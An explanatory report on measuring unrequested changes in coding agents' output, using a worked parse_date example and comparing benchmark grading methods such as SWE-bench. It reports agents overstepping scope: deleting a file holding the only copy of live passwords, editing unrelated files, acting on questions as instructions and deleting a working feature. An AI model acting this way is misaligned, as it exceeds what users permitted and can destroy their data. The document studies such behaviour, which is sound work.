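# Measuring unrequested changes in the output of coding agents

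## What counts as an unrequested change in a coding agent's output?

A coding agent is a language model that reads source code, edits files and runs commands in a loop to carry out a request written in ordinary language, such as "fix the crash when the date is empty". It looks for the relevant files, changes them, usually runs some tests, and returns the result. The software that gives the model tools, instructions and permissions is called the harness. Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI are examples of harnesses.

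An unrequested change is a change in the agent's output that falls outside the scope of the request, meaning that the request neither asks for it nor permits it. Agents often make such changes. An agent asked for a one-line repair may also rewrite the function, add a test file and write a paragraph of documentation. But a request can permit edits to files it doesn't mention. Someone who asks an agent to move a function into another file also permits edits to every file that uses the function, because those files would otherwise break. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) includes a test task in which the agent has to move a function and update the files that depend on it.

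Measuring unrequested changes relies on common practices in software projects. A project keeps its files and the history of their changes in a shared repository. Users and developers report bugs and request changes in issues. To address an issue, a developer submits a patch, which is the full set of line changes. A diff shows these changes line by line, with a plus sign before each added line and a minus sign before each deleted one. On the hosting site GitHub, the developer submits the patch as a pull request, a request for the project's maintainers to accept it. In code review, another developer reads the diff, comments on particular lines, asks for corrections, and then approves or rejects the change. Most projects also have a test suite, a collection of small programs that call the project's code and check the results.

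Researchers often evaluate agents on issues that a project has already closed, because each comes with a developer patch, the change the project's own developers made. They usually score the agent by running tests it could not see (the task tests), which seldom detect extra changes.

### The parse_date example

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, explain their method on a small hypothetical case, which is simple enough to carry through all the measures. A user reports in an issue that `parse_date("")`, a call to a date-reading function with empty text, raises an error. It should return `None`, the Python language's value for "nothing here". The developer adds two lines, which might look like this as a diff:

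```diff
 def parse_date(text):
+    if text == "":
+        return None
```

The agent's patch contains an equivalent fix and several other things.

| Piece of the agent's patch | What it does | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | Returns `None` for empty text | 2 |
| Type guard | Checks that the input is text before going on | 2 |
| Debug log | Writes the input to a log | 1 |
| Renamed local variable | Same behaviour under a different name | 3 |
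| New test file | Checks the function on empty text and other inputs | 20 |
| Changelog entry | Describes the fix in the project's list of changes | 2 |

The four code edits come from Goel and colleagues. The line counts, the test file and the changelog entry are invented for illustration. Each row is one unit, which is a contiguous block of changed lines that can be reverted on its own. A new file counts as one unit. The agent also wrote a short script to reproduce the error but deleted it before finishing, so it does not appear in the patch.

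The agent's patch is 30 lines long and the developer's is two, but only some of the 30 lines are a problem.

### Kinds of extra output

Sometimes an agent edits the right place but changes too much of it. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) define over-editing as a working repair that changes more existing code than the smallest fix requires. Their opening example is a function with an off-by-one error that can be fixed by changing one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks, type conversions, handling of missing values and a resampling step. Both versions pass the same five tests. The renamed variable in `parse_date` is a mild case of over-editing. Zhu and colleagues apply the term only to local repairs and exclude restructuring and new features, where the person may well want a broad rewrite.

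An agent can also edit a function or file that the request did not concern. If it had tidied up a neighbouring `format_date` function, the edit might have been small and correct, but the reviewer would still have had to think about a function that nobody had complained about. Do and colleagues use separate metrics for unintended changes to surrounding code, unrelated files that the agent modified, and files that it created without a request.

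Added tests and documentation are a different matter because they don't change the program's behaviour. Goel and colleagues sort every unit into code, tests, documentation, configuration, or edits to comments and formatting, and judge the code separately. This seems right. The test file and changelog entry make up 22 of the 30 lines in the `parse_date` patch, so a raw line count would mostly measure additions that a reviewer may welcome.

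Added behaviour is harder to spot by size. The type guard is only two lines long, but it can change what happens on inputs that the issue never mentioned. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes how such an addition arose in the astronomy library astropy. The issue requested a new argument for a function that writes tables. An agent working alone produced a 24-line patch that passed the hidden tests. In a second setup, one model reviewed the agent's plan and another criticized the review. The reviewer raised the case of a user calling a `read()` method separately, the critic let the point stand, and the agent wrote the method. It also removed an existing setting. The new patch was only eight lines longer, but it failed the tests. *Adversarial Review* classes both the added method and the removed setting as scope creep, a judgment that depends on what the issue implied as well as on the code.

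These kinds overlap. A type guard enlarges an edit and adds behaviour at once, and a study has to decide where to file it.

Finally, some side effects never appear in the patch. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four agent products the same casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two of the files were trash, but another was an old settings file that held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted it along with the trash, so a check for task completion would pass them. In some settings, side effects may be the more common problem. On Do and colleagues' code-writing tasks, Claude Code with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 modified unrelated files in 1% of cases and created unrequested files in 4.7%. A second model, acting as judge, flagged needless changes to the computing environment, such as newly installed packages,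 in 9.8%. This report focuses on the submitted changes and discusses other actions only where they affect how to measure those changes.

Sometimes a user requests no changes at all, so any edit is unrequested. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued real coding sessions with a simulated user who asked only "how" and "why" questions, such as why a piece of code was slow. Of the three models they compared, Kimi K3 treated such questions as instructions most often, at roughly twice the rate of the next model.

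*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back, and found 16,118. In 10.2% of these episodes, the agent had taken actions beyond the stated scope. Because that figure is a share of complaints, it does not give the share of sessions with extra changes, and it misses cases where developers deleted the extra changes without comment. It also leaves out some overreach that the paper put in another category. For example, when a developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column and the agent built a full migration workflow, the paper counted this as breaking an explicit constraint, a category that covers 38.3% of the episodes.

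### What extra changes cost, and when they are welcome

The usual case against extra changes rests on studies of human developers from before coding agents existed. Most directly, extra changes take up the reviewer's time. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed the logs of 9 million reviewed changes at Google. The median wait for a first response was less than an hour for small changes and about five hours for very large ones. The average number of comments also rose with size, up to 12.5 per change at around 1,250 lines. Large changes may be slow to review because they do harder things, so padding an easy change may not have the same effect. The `parse_date` patch is also unremarkable in size, since the median change at Google was 24 lines. But its extras give the reviewer six things to approve instead of one, and an agent can produce such patches all day.

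Defects are the second worry. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, 2013) used more than 250,000 changes from six open-source and five commercial projects to model which changes were later found to have introduced a bug. Changes that touched more files carried more risk in both groups of projects, as did changes that added many lines relative to the length of the files. These are associations, and they weakened when the study weighed risk against the amount of code a reviewer would have to inspect. Touching more files then still went with higher risk in the open-source projects, but with lower risk in the commercial ones. It is also unclear how far the result applies to the extras that agents add. The `parse_date` patch touches three files instead of one, but two of those are a test and a changelog, and a changelog entry is unlikely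 to break a program.

A third problem affects people who come to the project later. Developers often put unrelated changes into one submission, such as a bug fix and some cleanup, which researchers call a tangled change. In *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes*, Herzig and Zeller (2013) classified over 7,000 sets of changes by hand in five open-source Java projects. Between 7% and 20% of the bug fixes were tangled, which they regard as a lower bound because in most cases they could not tell whether a change was tangled. Anyone who then uses the project's history to find its buggiest files will count bugs against files that only the cleanup changed. On average, at least 16.6% of source files got the wrong bug count. In *The impact of tangled code changes on defect prediction models*, a later journal version of the work, tangling seems to have little effect on models that only sort files into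 buggy and bug-free, but it can make models that predict the number of bugs noticeably less accurate.

Herzig and Zeller write that tangled changes cause no trouble in development itself and make sense from a developer's point of view. If a misleading method name caused a bug, for example, they consider renaming the method part of the fix.

Some unrequested changes are welcome. A careful colleague who picked up the `parse_date` issue would probably add a test, because without one the bug could return unnoticed, and maintainers of some projects would send back a patch that lacked one. The colleague might also notice and fix an identical mistake in a neighboring function. Few people would call this misconduct, and some would be annoyed if the colleague had seen the second bug and left it. An agent that always makes the smallest possible change is therefore not obviously the ideal. Besides overreach,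 which is doing more than the scope allows, an agent can underreach by doing less than the scope requires, for instance by stopping the error in `parse_date` without making it return `None`. A measure that counts only surplus changes will give a good score to an agent that leaves work undone.

### What any measure needs

Measuring unrequested change requires a record of what changed, a standard for what was wanted, and a rule for comparing the two.

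The usual record of an agent's changes is the patch, which fully captures the final contents of the project's files but nothing else. To catch changes such as deleted passwords, Qu and colleagues had to intercept the agent's shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). They also had to collect its event log, because the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files bypass the shell. In addition, they took snapshots of the file system before and after each run.

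Most of the difficulty lies in setting the standard for what counts as requested. Qu and colleagues define *A* as the set of actions that the prompt authorizes, explicitly or implicitly. They call an action overeager if it lies outside *A* and either alters something or reads from a place listed in advance as sensitive. The definition is exact, but someone still has to decide what belongs in *A*, and two sensible people could disagree when the request is vague. Lim and Neo instead use what a reasonable user would expect, but people could also disagree about what is reasonable. Other researchers avoid the question by using a proxy for the user's wishes, such as the developer patch, the smallest known fix or the task tests.

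The comparison rule alone can change the answer. Compared with the developer patch, the agent's 30-line `parse_date` patch is 15 times too large if all lines are counted, and four times too large if only lines of program code are counted. Goel and colleagues instead revert each code unit in turn and rerun the task's test. Applied to the same patch, their method shows that one unit in four is needed.

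## Why do standard coding benchmarks rarely penalize extra changes?

Most coding benchmarks score a patch by running tests, and the patch's size and location don't affect the score. The best-known example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from about 90,000 pull requests, keeping those that maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. Each task also needed at least one test that failed before the developer's patch and passed after it. OpenAI later hired 93 developers to filter out tasks with overly specific or irrelevant tests, which produced SWE-bench Verified, a widely used subset of 500 tasks.

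### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench's *Harness API* documents the grading program. (The word "harness" in its title refers to this program, not to the software around the model.) Grading takes five steps:

1. The program starts an isolated copy of the project as it stood before the developers fixed the issue.
2. It applies the agent's patch. If the first command for doing so fails, it tries three others.
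3. It takes the test files that the developers changed in their own pull request and puts the developers' versions in place, which discards any edits the agent made to those files.
4. It runs those test files and reads the result of each test from the output.
5. It checks the results against two lists. The fail-to-pass list contains the tests that should start to pass, and the pass-to-pass list contains those that should keep passing.

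The task counts as resolved only if the patch satisfies both lists in full. The program has a label for partial fixes, but they don't count toward the resolve rate, the share of tasks an agent resolves. The program also checks that the patch isn't empty and saves the resulting diff in a log file, but no later grading step uses the diff.

If the `parse_date` issue were a SWE-bench task, the fail-to-pass list would contain one test, which checks that `parse_date("")` returns `None`. The pass-to-pass list might contain a few tests on ordinary dates. Both the developer's two-line patch and the agent's 30-line patch would resolve the task.

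| Extra in the agent's patch | Why the score stays the same | What would lose the point |
|---|---|---|
| Type guard | The listed tests all supply text, which the guard lets through | A listed test supplies something else, such as a ready-made date object |
| Debug log | No listed test reads the log | The logging line itself crashes |
| Renamed local variable | The function behaves as before | The agent missed one use of the old name, and a listed test runs that line |
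| New test file | The grading program doesn't run it | The file interferes with the developers' tests, for example through a shared setting |
| Changelog entry | No listed test reads it | A listed test checks the changelog, which would be unusual |

An agent can therefore lose the point if an extra edit makes a listed test fail. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* also describes tasks that end without a result, usually because the patch did not apply, the isolated copy did not start or the run took too long. An extra edit could cause some of these failures, but a changelog entry or a renamed variable is unlikely to. The rule for existing tests is also slightly lenient, because a pass-to-pass test still counts as maintained if an edit causes the test software to skip it.

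A patch's score does not drop when it breaks something that no listed test covers. If the agent had also tidied the neighbouring `format_date` function and broken it, the patch would still count as resolved as long as the tests for `format_date` were in a file that the developers' pull request had not touched. Training a model on such pass-or-fail results does not discourage extra changes that leave the listed tests passing.

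SWE-bench also has no tasks in which the right answer is to change nothing, because every task needs a test that the original code fails. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) shows why such tasks would be informative. It asked agents to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct, with 25 runs per model. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary code edits in 64% of its runs, Sonnet 5.5 in all of them and Fable 5.1 in 80%. In its other five runs, Fable deleted the feature. The word "fix" may explain part of this, because it implies that something is wrong. When the agents also had an external checker, which reported nothing to act on, they left the code alone in all 75 runs.

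### The case for grading by tests

Jimenez and colleagues wanted tasks that were hard to solve but easy to check, and tests suit this purpose well. The project's developers have already written them, so each new task needs little human work. The results don't depend on a reviewer's taste, and other researchers can rerun the tests on the same patch. Writing new tests takes much more work. For *EDIT-Bench* (2025), Chi, Chen and colleagues collected real editing requests from users of a code editor extension and had five programmers write the tests. They managed to turn 109 of about 470 requests that seemed interesting into problems.

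Tests also allow for different solutions, since most issues have many correct ones. An agent could fix `parse_date` with `if len(text) == 0` where the developer wrote `if text == ""`, and comparing the text would penalize the agent for no good reason. Jimenez and colleagues present the freedom to depart from the developer's patch as one of the benchmark's strengths, and Chi and colleagues told their programmers to write tests that would accept different implementations. However, one EDIT-Bench test searches the code for the exact text `traceback.format_exc()`. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur found in *Edit, But Verify* (2026) that this test rejected a solution that logged the error the way Python recommends.

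A limit on patch size could be just as unfair. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) reports that Claude Opus solved tasks with larger patches than the developers' on the FeatBench benchmark and with smaller ones on FeatureBench. An extra file may connect a new feature to the rest of the program, and a long, explicit solution can be easier to review than a short, dense one. The paper therefore recommends comparing the agent's patch with the developers' and looking for the reason behind any large difference.

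Moreover, existing tests already reject some correct patches, and a rule about scope would add another way for a correct patch to fail. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark, which it had helped to create. It had audited the tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that rejected working solutions.

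Test-based grading does penalize some harmful extra changes. Besides the tests for the issue itself, SWE-bench runs a median of 51 tests per task to check that existing functions still work. Defenders of this approach can also argue that extra changes that break nothing are for the project's reviewers to judge, and that a benchmark of whether agents can fix bugs may ignore them.

This seems to me a strong case for letting tests decide whether a patch works, but a weaker one for reporting only test results. A benchmark could publish a scope score next to the resolve rate without failing any correct patch. The last argument also assumes that the tests catch most of the damage.

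### How much the tests miss

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers' pull request changed, so it can miss failures in the project's other tests. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's available tests on 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. Not counting failures that concerned only coding style, 7.8% of the patches failed.

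Even a full test suite doesn't test every behavior, so Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, a tool that looks for differences in behavior between the agent's patch and the developer's. PatchDiff first runs the existing tests and records which functions they call on the way to the changed code. It then gives a language model both patches and the relevant code, and asks it to write tests that pass under one patch and fail under the other. To remove unreliable tests, it runs each one 20 times under each patch and keeps only those that pass every time under one patch and fail at least once under the other. PatchDiff found such tests for 29.6% of the passing patches.

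Wang and colleagues then compared 77 of these patches with the developers' by hand to find the cause of each difference.

| Cause of the different behaviour | Patches (of 77) |
|---|---|
| Both patches change the same behaviour, but in different ways | 36 |
| The agent's patch adds or alters behaviour that the developer patch leaves alone | 21 |
| The two patches have no change in behaviour in common | 16 |
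| The agent's patch lacks a change that the developer patch makes | 4 |

Additions were thus about five times as common as omissions. Of the 21 patches with additions, 13 handled extra cases, much like the type guard in `parse_date`. The other eight changed program logic that the developers had left alone. If the sample is typical, about 8% of all passing patches differ from the developer patch by adding behaviour of this kind. The true share could be higher, since PatchDiff finds only the differences that its tests trigger.

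A patch can behave differently from the developer's patch without being wrong. Wang and colleagues judged 22 of the 77 patches to be certainly incorrect and traced eight of these to faulty additions. One patch for the web framework Django fixed the reported bug but also repeated a nearby line of code, which put duplicate entries into a list. Only four patches were certainly correct. In two of those, the difference came from a change in the developer patch that was unrelated to the issue, so a penalty for departing from that patch would have penalized the agent for leaving out the unrelated change. For the remaining 51, Wang and colleagues could not decide whether the patch was right because the issue did not specify the behaviour. An automatic penalty for added behaviour would have to decide many such cases.

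Extrapolating from the sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of passing patches are incorrect. In a study that Goel and colleagues cite, maintainers would not have merged a far larger share, roughly half. The three agents resolved 53% to 62% of the tasks. The 18 newer models that Goel and colleagues tested resolved 64% to 89%, and their errors may follow a different pattern.

Some benchmarks have far fewer tests than SWE-bench. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur audited EDIT-Bench and CanItEdit, which give a model some code and an instruction to edit it, without the repeated steps of an agent. CanItEdit has 105 Python problems that programmers wrote for the benchmark, with a median of 13 tests per problem. These tests run nearly every line of the reference solutions. EDIT-Bench has a median of four tests per problem, and 14 of its problems have only one.

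Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur could measure how much code the tests run for 91 of the EDIT-Bench problems. In the median problem, the tests ran 40% of the whole file and 86% of the lines that the edit had changed. In 39 problems, they ran less than 75% of the changed lines. For 59% of those 39, the tests would not detect changes outside the part that the user wanted edited. This last figure is less certain than the others because it relies on a language model's labels, only some of which the auditors checked by hand.

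In one EDIT-Bench problem, the request is to add dropout layers, which randomly switch off parts of a neural network during training. The tests count the dropout layers, so a model that also changed the size of the network's filters would still pass. Tests do sometimes catch unrequested changes. In a problem that none of 40 models solved, the request was to add a method called `save_table`. Five of the 12 strongest models also removed an existing method called `print_table`, a failure that Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur attribute to the models rather than the tests.

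The choice of problems may also hide over-editing. Chi and colleagues left out trivial and stylistic requests, such as adding a single parameter or a comment. An oversized edit would probably be most obvious on requests like these.

### Do newer benchmarks score scope?

Criticism of SWE-bench Verified has so far focused on problems other than extra changes. OpenAI objected to the faulty tests and to contamination, meaning that models may have seen the tasks and their solutions during training. It now recommends SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor that also grades with tests. The research institute Epoch AI labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* but still uses 484 of the 500 tasks. Other researchers still use it too, and most of the patches that Goel and colleagues analysed in 2026 come from it.

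Test-based grading remains common. DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark of 113 long tasks in five programming languages, comes with its own tests, which Goel and colleagues used to grade patches. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists successors to SWE-bench that add programming languages, issues with images, whole new features or longer tasks. These additions broaden the work agents must do, but they don't in themselves penalize extra changes.

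CanItEdit was an early partial exception. Alongside its pass rate, it reports ExcessCode, a measure based on changed lines that the tests never run. This would catch a new function that nothing calls, but it would miss most of the extras in `parse_date`. The log line, the lines with the renamed variable and the first line of the type guard all run whenever a test calls the function with an ordinary date. Only the guard's second line, which handles input that isn't text, would count as excess.

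Several studies from 2026 measure scope more directly. Do and colleagues' SWE-MISBEHAVIOR has separate metrics for unintended edits and unrequested files. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark about software that runs AI models for users, reports test results along with how many more or fewer lines, files, functions and classes an agent changed than the developers did. These figures compare only totals, so an agent that edits one wrong function instead of the right one still matches the developers' function count exactly. *SWE-Serve* calls the figures coarse and warns that a correct solution may differ in scope from the developers' without being worse.

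*Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026), a pilot study, avoids that problem by specifying in advance which parts of the project the agent should change and which it must not touch. It then calculates precision, the share of the agent's edits that were expected, and recall, the share of expected edits that the agent made. Suppose the expected edits for `parse_date` were to the source file and a test file. The agent changed both and also the changelog, so its recall would be 100% and its precision 67%. If the study counted whole files, the type guard would not lower precision, because it is in a file that the agent was supposed to edit. Someone also has to list the expected edits for every task, so the method loses some of the convenience that made tests attractive.

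In a third approach, *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) grades a patch against written criteria for the task, without running the code. Its instructions for writing the criteria require four to eight on the scope and sufficiency of the edits, which should penalize changes to unrelated files and reward minimal diffs. Other criteria cover mass renaming, needless changes to dependencies, and whether the patch does what the request describes. Such criteria could penalize the type guard and the debug log in `parse_date`, which the tests do not penalize. But a grader who took "minimal" literally might also penalize the agent for its 20-line test file, even if the project's maintainers would have wanted it.

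## What does comparing a patch with the developer's own show?

The `parse_date` issue calls for `None` in place of an error, but it doesn't specify how large the change should be. Typical patch sizes don't provide a general standard, because they vary widely between sets of tasks. In the tasks that *SWE-Touch* (2026) used, the average developer patch changed 13 lines on SWE-bench Verified, 361 on SWE-bench Pro and 730 on DeepSWE. Patch sizes also vary with the kind of request. In *RealSWE* (2026), whose tasks come from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, developer patches averaged 82 lines for bug fixes and 187 for new features. To judge whether a patch is too large, researchers therefore need a reference patch for the same task, and the developer patch is usually the only one they have.

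### Counting lines, files and branches

*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) uses several measures of size, including total changes (lines added plus lines deleted) and net changes (lines added minus lines deleted). GPT-5.4's rewrite of the off-by-one function, which deleted five lines and inserted 60, has 65 total changes and 55 net changes. Net changes show how much the program has grown, but they can miss rewriting. A patch that replaces ten lines with ten others has 20 total changes and no net changes. The ratio of the agent's net changes to the developer's is also undefined when the developer's patch has zero net changes, as it does when the developer fixes a bug by replacing one line with another.

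The number of edited files roughly indicates how widely a patch spreads. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a piece of code, and it rises by one with each `if` or loop. Luo and colleagues calculate it for each entire edited file before and after the patch, and take the difference. In the source file of the `parse_date` example, the developer's patch adds one branch and the agent's adds two, one for the fix and one for the type guard. The log and the renamed variable add none. The guard therefore accounts for half of the agent's increase in complexity, but only two of the 30 lines in a line count.

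For each task, Luo and colleagues divide the agent's figure by the developer's. They average these ratios over the tasks the agent solved and subtract 100%, so zero means the same size. The `parse_date` patch, with its ratio of 15, would count as +1,400%.

### How much larger are agents' patches?

Luo and colleagues took 28 systems from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in November 2025 and compared their patches with the developers' own. On the tasks it solved, every system made more total changes on average than the developers had. The median increase across the systems was 121.78%, which means the median system changed a little over twice as many lines as the developers. The median increases in the other measures were 80.91% for net changes, 13.06% for edited files and 43.99% for complexity.

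The systems ranged from +18% total changes for Agentless to +15,143% for one from the company Zai. Edits to tests and to scripts for reproducing the bug explain much of the largest increases. Luo and colleagues checked the solved patches by hand and found such edits in 79% to 100% of them for each of the four systems above +1,000%, while the median system had only seven such patches. These edits probably inflate the complexity figures too, since the three systems with the most total changes also added the most complexity. Luo and colleagues interpret the extra complexity as added branching in the program itself, which is a safe reading only for systems that didn't edit the tests.

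Tests can't fully explain the extra changes, though. Five of the 28 systems had no test or script edits in any solved patch but still made between 18% and 98% more total changes than the developers.

Goel and colleagues broke the lines down by type for 18 newer models on SWE-bench Verified, all running in Copilot CLI. They sorted most changes by file path and name. The second column below gives the same three counts for the `parse_date` patch.

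| Lines counted | Ratio for the `parse_date` patch | Median ratio of the 18 models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lines | 15 | 2.33 | 0.94 to 5.10 |
| Lines outside test files | 5 | 1.09 | 0.79 to 2.03 |
| Code only | 4 | 0.86 | 0.72 to 1.36 |

Leaving out the 20-line test file cuts the `parse_date` ratio from 15 to 5, and leaving out the changelog entry as well cuts it to 4. The same exclusions bring the models' median ratio below 1. Test files accounted for 60% of the lines the agents changed. When only code is counted, 14 of the 18 models changed fewer lines than the developers. The exceptions were three Gemini Flash models and Claude Haiku 4.5.

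The first row of the table is also somewhat unfair to the agents. The developers' pull requests in SWE-bench all changed test files, but the benchmark stores those changes separately from the developer patch. Tests therefore count toward the size of an agent's patch but not the developer's. If the developer of `parse_date` had written a 13-line test, counting it would reduce the ratio from 15 to 2.

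Part of the gap between the two studies comes from how they combine results across tasks, though newer models may also write more concise code than the systems Luo and colleagues studied. Goel and colleagues divide the agent's total lines of code by the developers' total, which gives large patches more weight. Luo and colleagues average the ratios for each task, so a task with a tiny developer patch can have a large effect. Suppose an agent writes 8 lines of code where the developer wrote 2, and 90 lines on another task where the developer wrote 100. The average of the two ratios is 2.45, or +145%, while the ratio of the sums is 0.96, or −4%.

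A median over tasks is less sensitive to a few extreme cases. For code, Goel and colleagues report a median per-task ratio of exactly 1.00. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* also found medians near 1 on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness, whether it counted lines, files or functions. The paper takes the logarithm of each ratio, so that a patch twice the size of the developer's and a patch half its size are equally far from zero.

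In that study, Opus edited roughly as many files as the developers (0.8 to 1.25 times as many) in 54% of the runs that solved a task, compared with 41% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 17% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Three Qwen models, run in a different harness, edited more than twice as many files as the developers in 60% to 70% of their successful runs. Each model solved a different set of tasks, so these figures don't show that a stronger model would write a smaller patch for the same task.

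A ratio below 1 isn't necessarily a good sign either. The same study found that failed runs were more likely than successful ones to produce a patch smaller than the developers'. The ratio can also be low because the reference patch is long. Opus solved tasks in FeatureBench with smaller patches than the developers'. FeatureBench builds its tasks by deleting working code from a project and asking the agent to restore it. Comments and built-in documentation make up 34% of the lines in its reference patches, and an agent can pass the tests without restoring that text.

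The same agent can have a ratio below 1 on one set of tasks and above 1 on another. *MemRepair* (2026) describes an agent that repairs software bugs, mainly security flaws. On a set of C++ tasks, it changed 24 lines on average where developers had changed 70, often because the developers had also reorganized or cleaned up the code. On a set of memory-safety flaws, it wrote longer fixes than the developers, 17 lines against 10, because it tended to insert extra checks.

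### Which files and functions did only the agent touch?

To compare where the two patches make changes, which their size doesn't show, a researcher can list the files that the agent changed but the developer did not. The same method works for functions.

For `parse_date`, comparing files picks out only the test file and the changelog, the two additions a reviewer is most likely to welcome. It misses the type guard, the debug log and the renamed variable because they are in the same file as the fix. Comparing functions misses them too, because all three are inside `parse_date`. If the agent had also tidied the neighbouring `format_date` function, comparing functions would catch that edit, because the developer changed the file but not that function.

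Goel and colleagues compared 14,591 blocks of code from agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified with the developers' patches, function by function. Of these blocks, 2,607 (18%) lay outside every function that the developer patch touched. Most of the agents' code changes were therefore in functions that the developers had also changed, where comparing locations can't distinguish a fix from an unrequested change.

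The 18% is not an estimate of unrequested code either, because a fix can depend on code outside the developer's functions. A new helper function is outside them by definition, and so is an import, the line at the top of a file that makes code from another file available.

Older studies of automatic repair used location for a different purpose, to check whether an agent had looked in the right place. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) counts an agent as successful if the files it changed include all the files in the developer patch. On bugs that needed changes in several places, OpenAI's Codex met this standard for 75% of bugs, Claude Code for 66%, Gemini CLI for 49% and Qwen Code for 40%. The rule doesn't penalize extra files, so an agent that edited every file in the project would score 100%. *MemRepair* warns that a high score can reflect unfocused editing. On a security benchmark, its own agent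 covered the developers' files in 60% of tasks and solved 58% of all tasks. SWE-agent, using a different model, covered them in 67.5% but solved only 31.5%.

### Changes that one edit forces elsewhere

Some edits outside the obvious place are necessary consequences of another edit, and these are often called ripple edits. For example, renaming a function means updating the code that calls it. If an agent adds a package that the project needs, a tool may rewrite the lock file, which records the exact version of every installed package and can run to thousands of lines. Some projects also contain generated files, which a program produces from other files, so they change whenever their source does.

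Subtracting the files the developer edited removes ripple edits only if the agent and the developer chose the same solution. Suppose the agent fixes a bug by adding an argument to a function, and the developer fixes it inside the function. The agent then has to edit every file that calls the function, and all of those files count as extra. The agent's design requires these edits, although a reviewer might still object to the design.

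Sorting changes by type solves part of the problem. Goel and colleagues count lock files as configuration, so a rewritten lock file doesn't raise the code ratio, but a generated source file would usually still count as code.

Another approach is to decide in advance which files the agent may change. Do and colleagues could do this because they wrote the requests themselves. In their 1,161 tasks about moving a function, for example, the agent may also change the files that use it. If the agent changes even one other existing file, the run counts as a violation. They ignore files that are created automatically when a program runs. They check changes to text and other non-code files by hand, because running a program can alter these files without the agent intending it.

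Across all the file-management tasks, which also include deleting files, agents in the OpenHands harness changed unrelated files in 2% of runs with GPT-5, 12.5% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 21.5% with Qwen-Coder-30B.

Checking a patch against a list of allowed files misses unrequested changes inside those files. Do and colleagues therefore also compare the contents of files, by parsing the code into imports, variables, classes and functions. On their code-writing tasks, GPT-5 in OpenHands changed unrelated files in 0.5% of runs, but in 59% it altered the description at the top of the function, which it should have left unchanged.

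### How good a reference is the developer patch?

Developers also make changes that a task doesn't need, but all these comparisons treat the developer's patch as a record of what the task needed. The most detailed evidence of such changes comes from *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2020). The study covered 3,498 bug-fixing commits (sets of changes saved together in a project's history) from 28 Java projects. Four people independently labelled each changed line, and a label stood if at least three agreed.

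By their estimate, 17% to 32% of all changes in these commits corrected the bug. Much of the rest was tests and documentation, as in the agents' patches. Within the program's own code, the share was 66% to 87%, so up to a third of the code changes may have done something else. If the reference patches in SWE-bench are similar, an agent with a code ratio of 1 may have added as much unrelated code as the developer did. The shares may differ in SWE-bench, because it contains Python projects and selected pull requests.

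Herbold and colleagues also found that no label reached three votes for 14.3% of the lines in the program's own code, mostly because the labellers disagreed about whether the change was part of the fix. Making a cleaner reference would therefore require judgments on which experienced readers disagree.

Wang and colleagues give a small example of this mixing from the mathematics library SymPy. The developers added a missing comma to the text the library produces for a one-element tuple. In the same patch, they rewrote a neighbouring line without changing its effect. The patch is so short that this one line noticeably changes the denominator.

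On harder benchmarks, developers' patches can go much further beyond what the tests require. Goel and colleagues compared two models with the developers on SWE-bench Pro and found that the models changed about nine blocks of code per task, while the developers changed about 12. The tests required less than half of the developers' code. Goel and colleagues conclude that the developers' patches are a weak standard for how small a solution could be.

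A developer patch can also leave something out. Wang and colleagues note that the extra cases some agents handled might make the program more robust, or might be unnecessary or harmful. A size ratio counts the extra code as excess in either case.

Finally, a correct fix may be in a different place from the developers' fix. *Beyond Accuracy* argues that an agent that misses one of the developers' files cannot produce a correct fix, though it concedes that equivalent patches may change different files. The results in *MemRepair* contradict the first claim, at least if passing tests counts as a fix. Of the agent's 116 successful repairs on the security benchmark, 30 didn't change all of the files the developers had changed. In some of these, the developers had also changed files that don't affect how the program runs. In others, they had repaired a basic function, while the agent blocked the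 dangerous input in the code that calls that function.

A repair in the calling code may be narrower than the developers' repair. For example, if a web form crashes when it passes empty text to `parse_date`, the agent might make the form check for empty text first. The form would no longer crash, but any other part of the program that passes empty text to `parse_date` still would. A reviewer can use the mismatch in files to decide where to look, but not to judge whether the agent did too much, too little or something equally good.

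### Separating mixed changes

Agents and developers both mix changes with different purposes, so some researchers try to separate them through commit untangling, which divides a patch into smaller commits with one purpose each. It might divide the agent's `parse_date` patch into one commit with the fix, the test and the changelog entry, a second with the debug log and a third with the renamed variable. A researcher could then count the lines in the commits that serve the request. The type guard would be hard to place, because it could belong with the fix as part of "handle bad input" or in a commit of its own.

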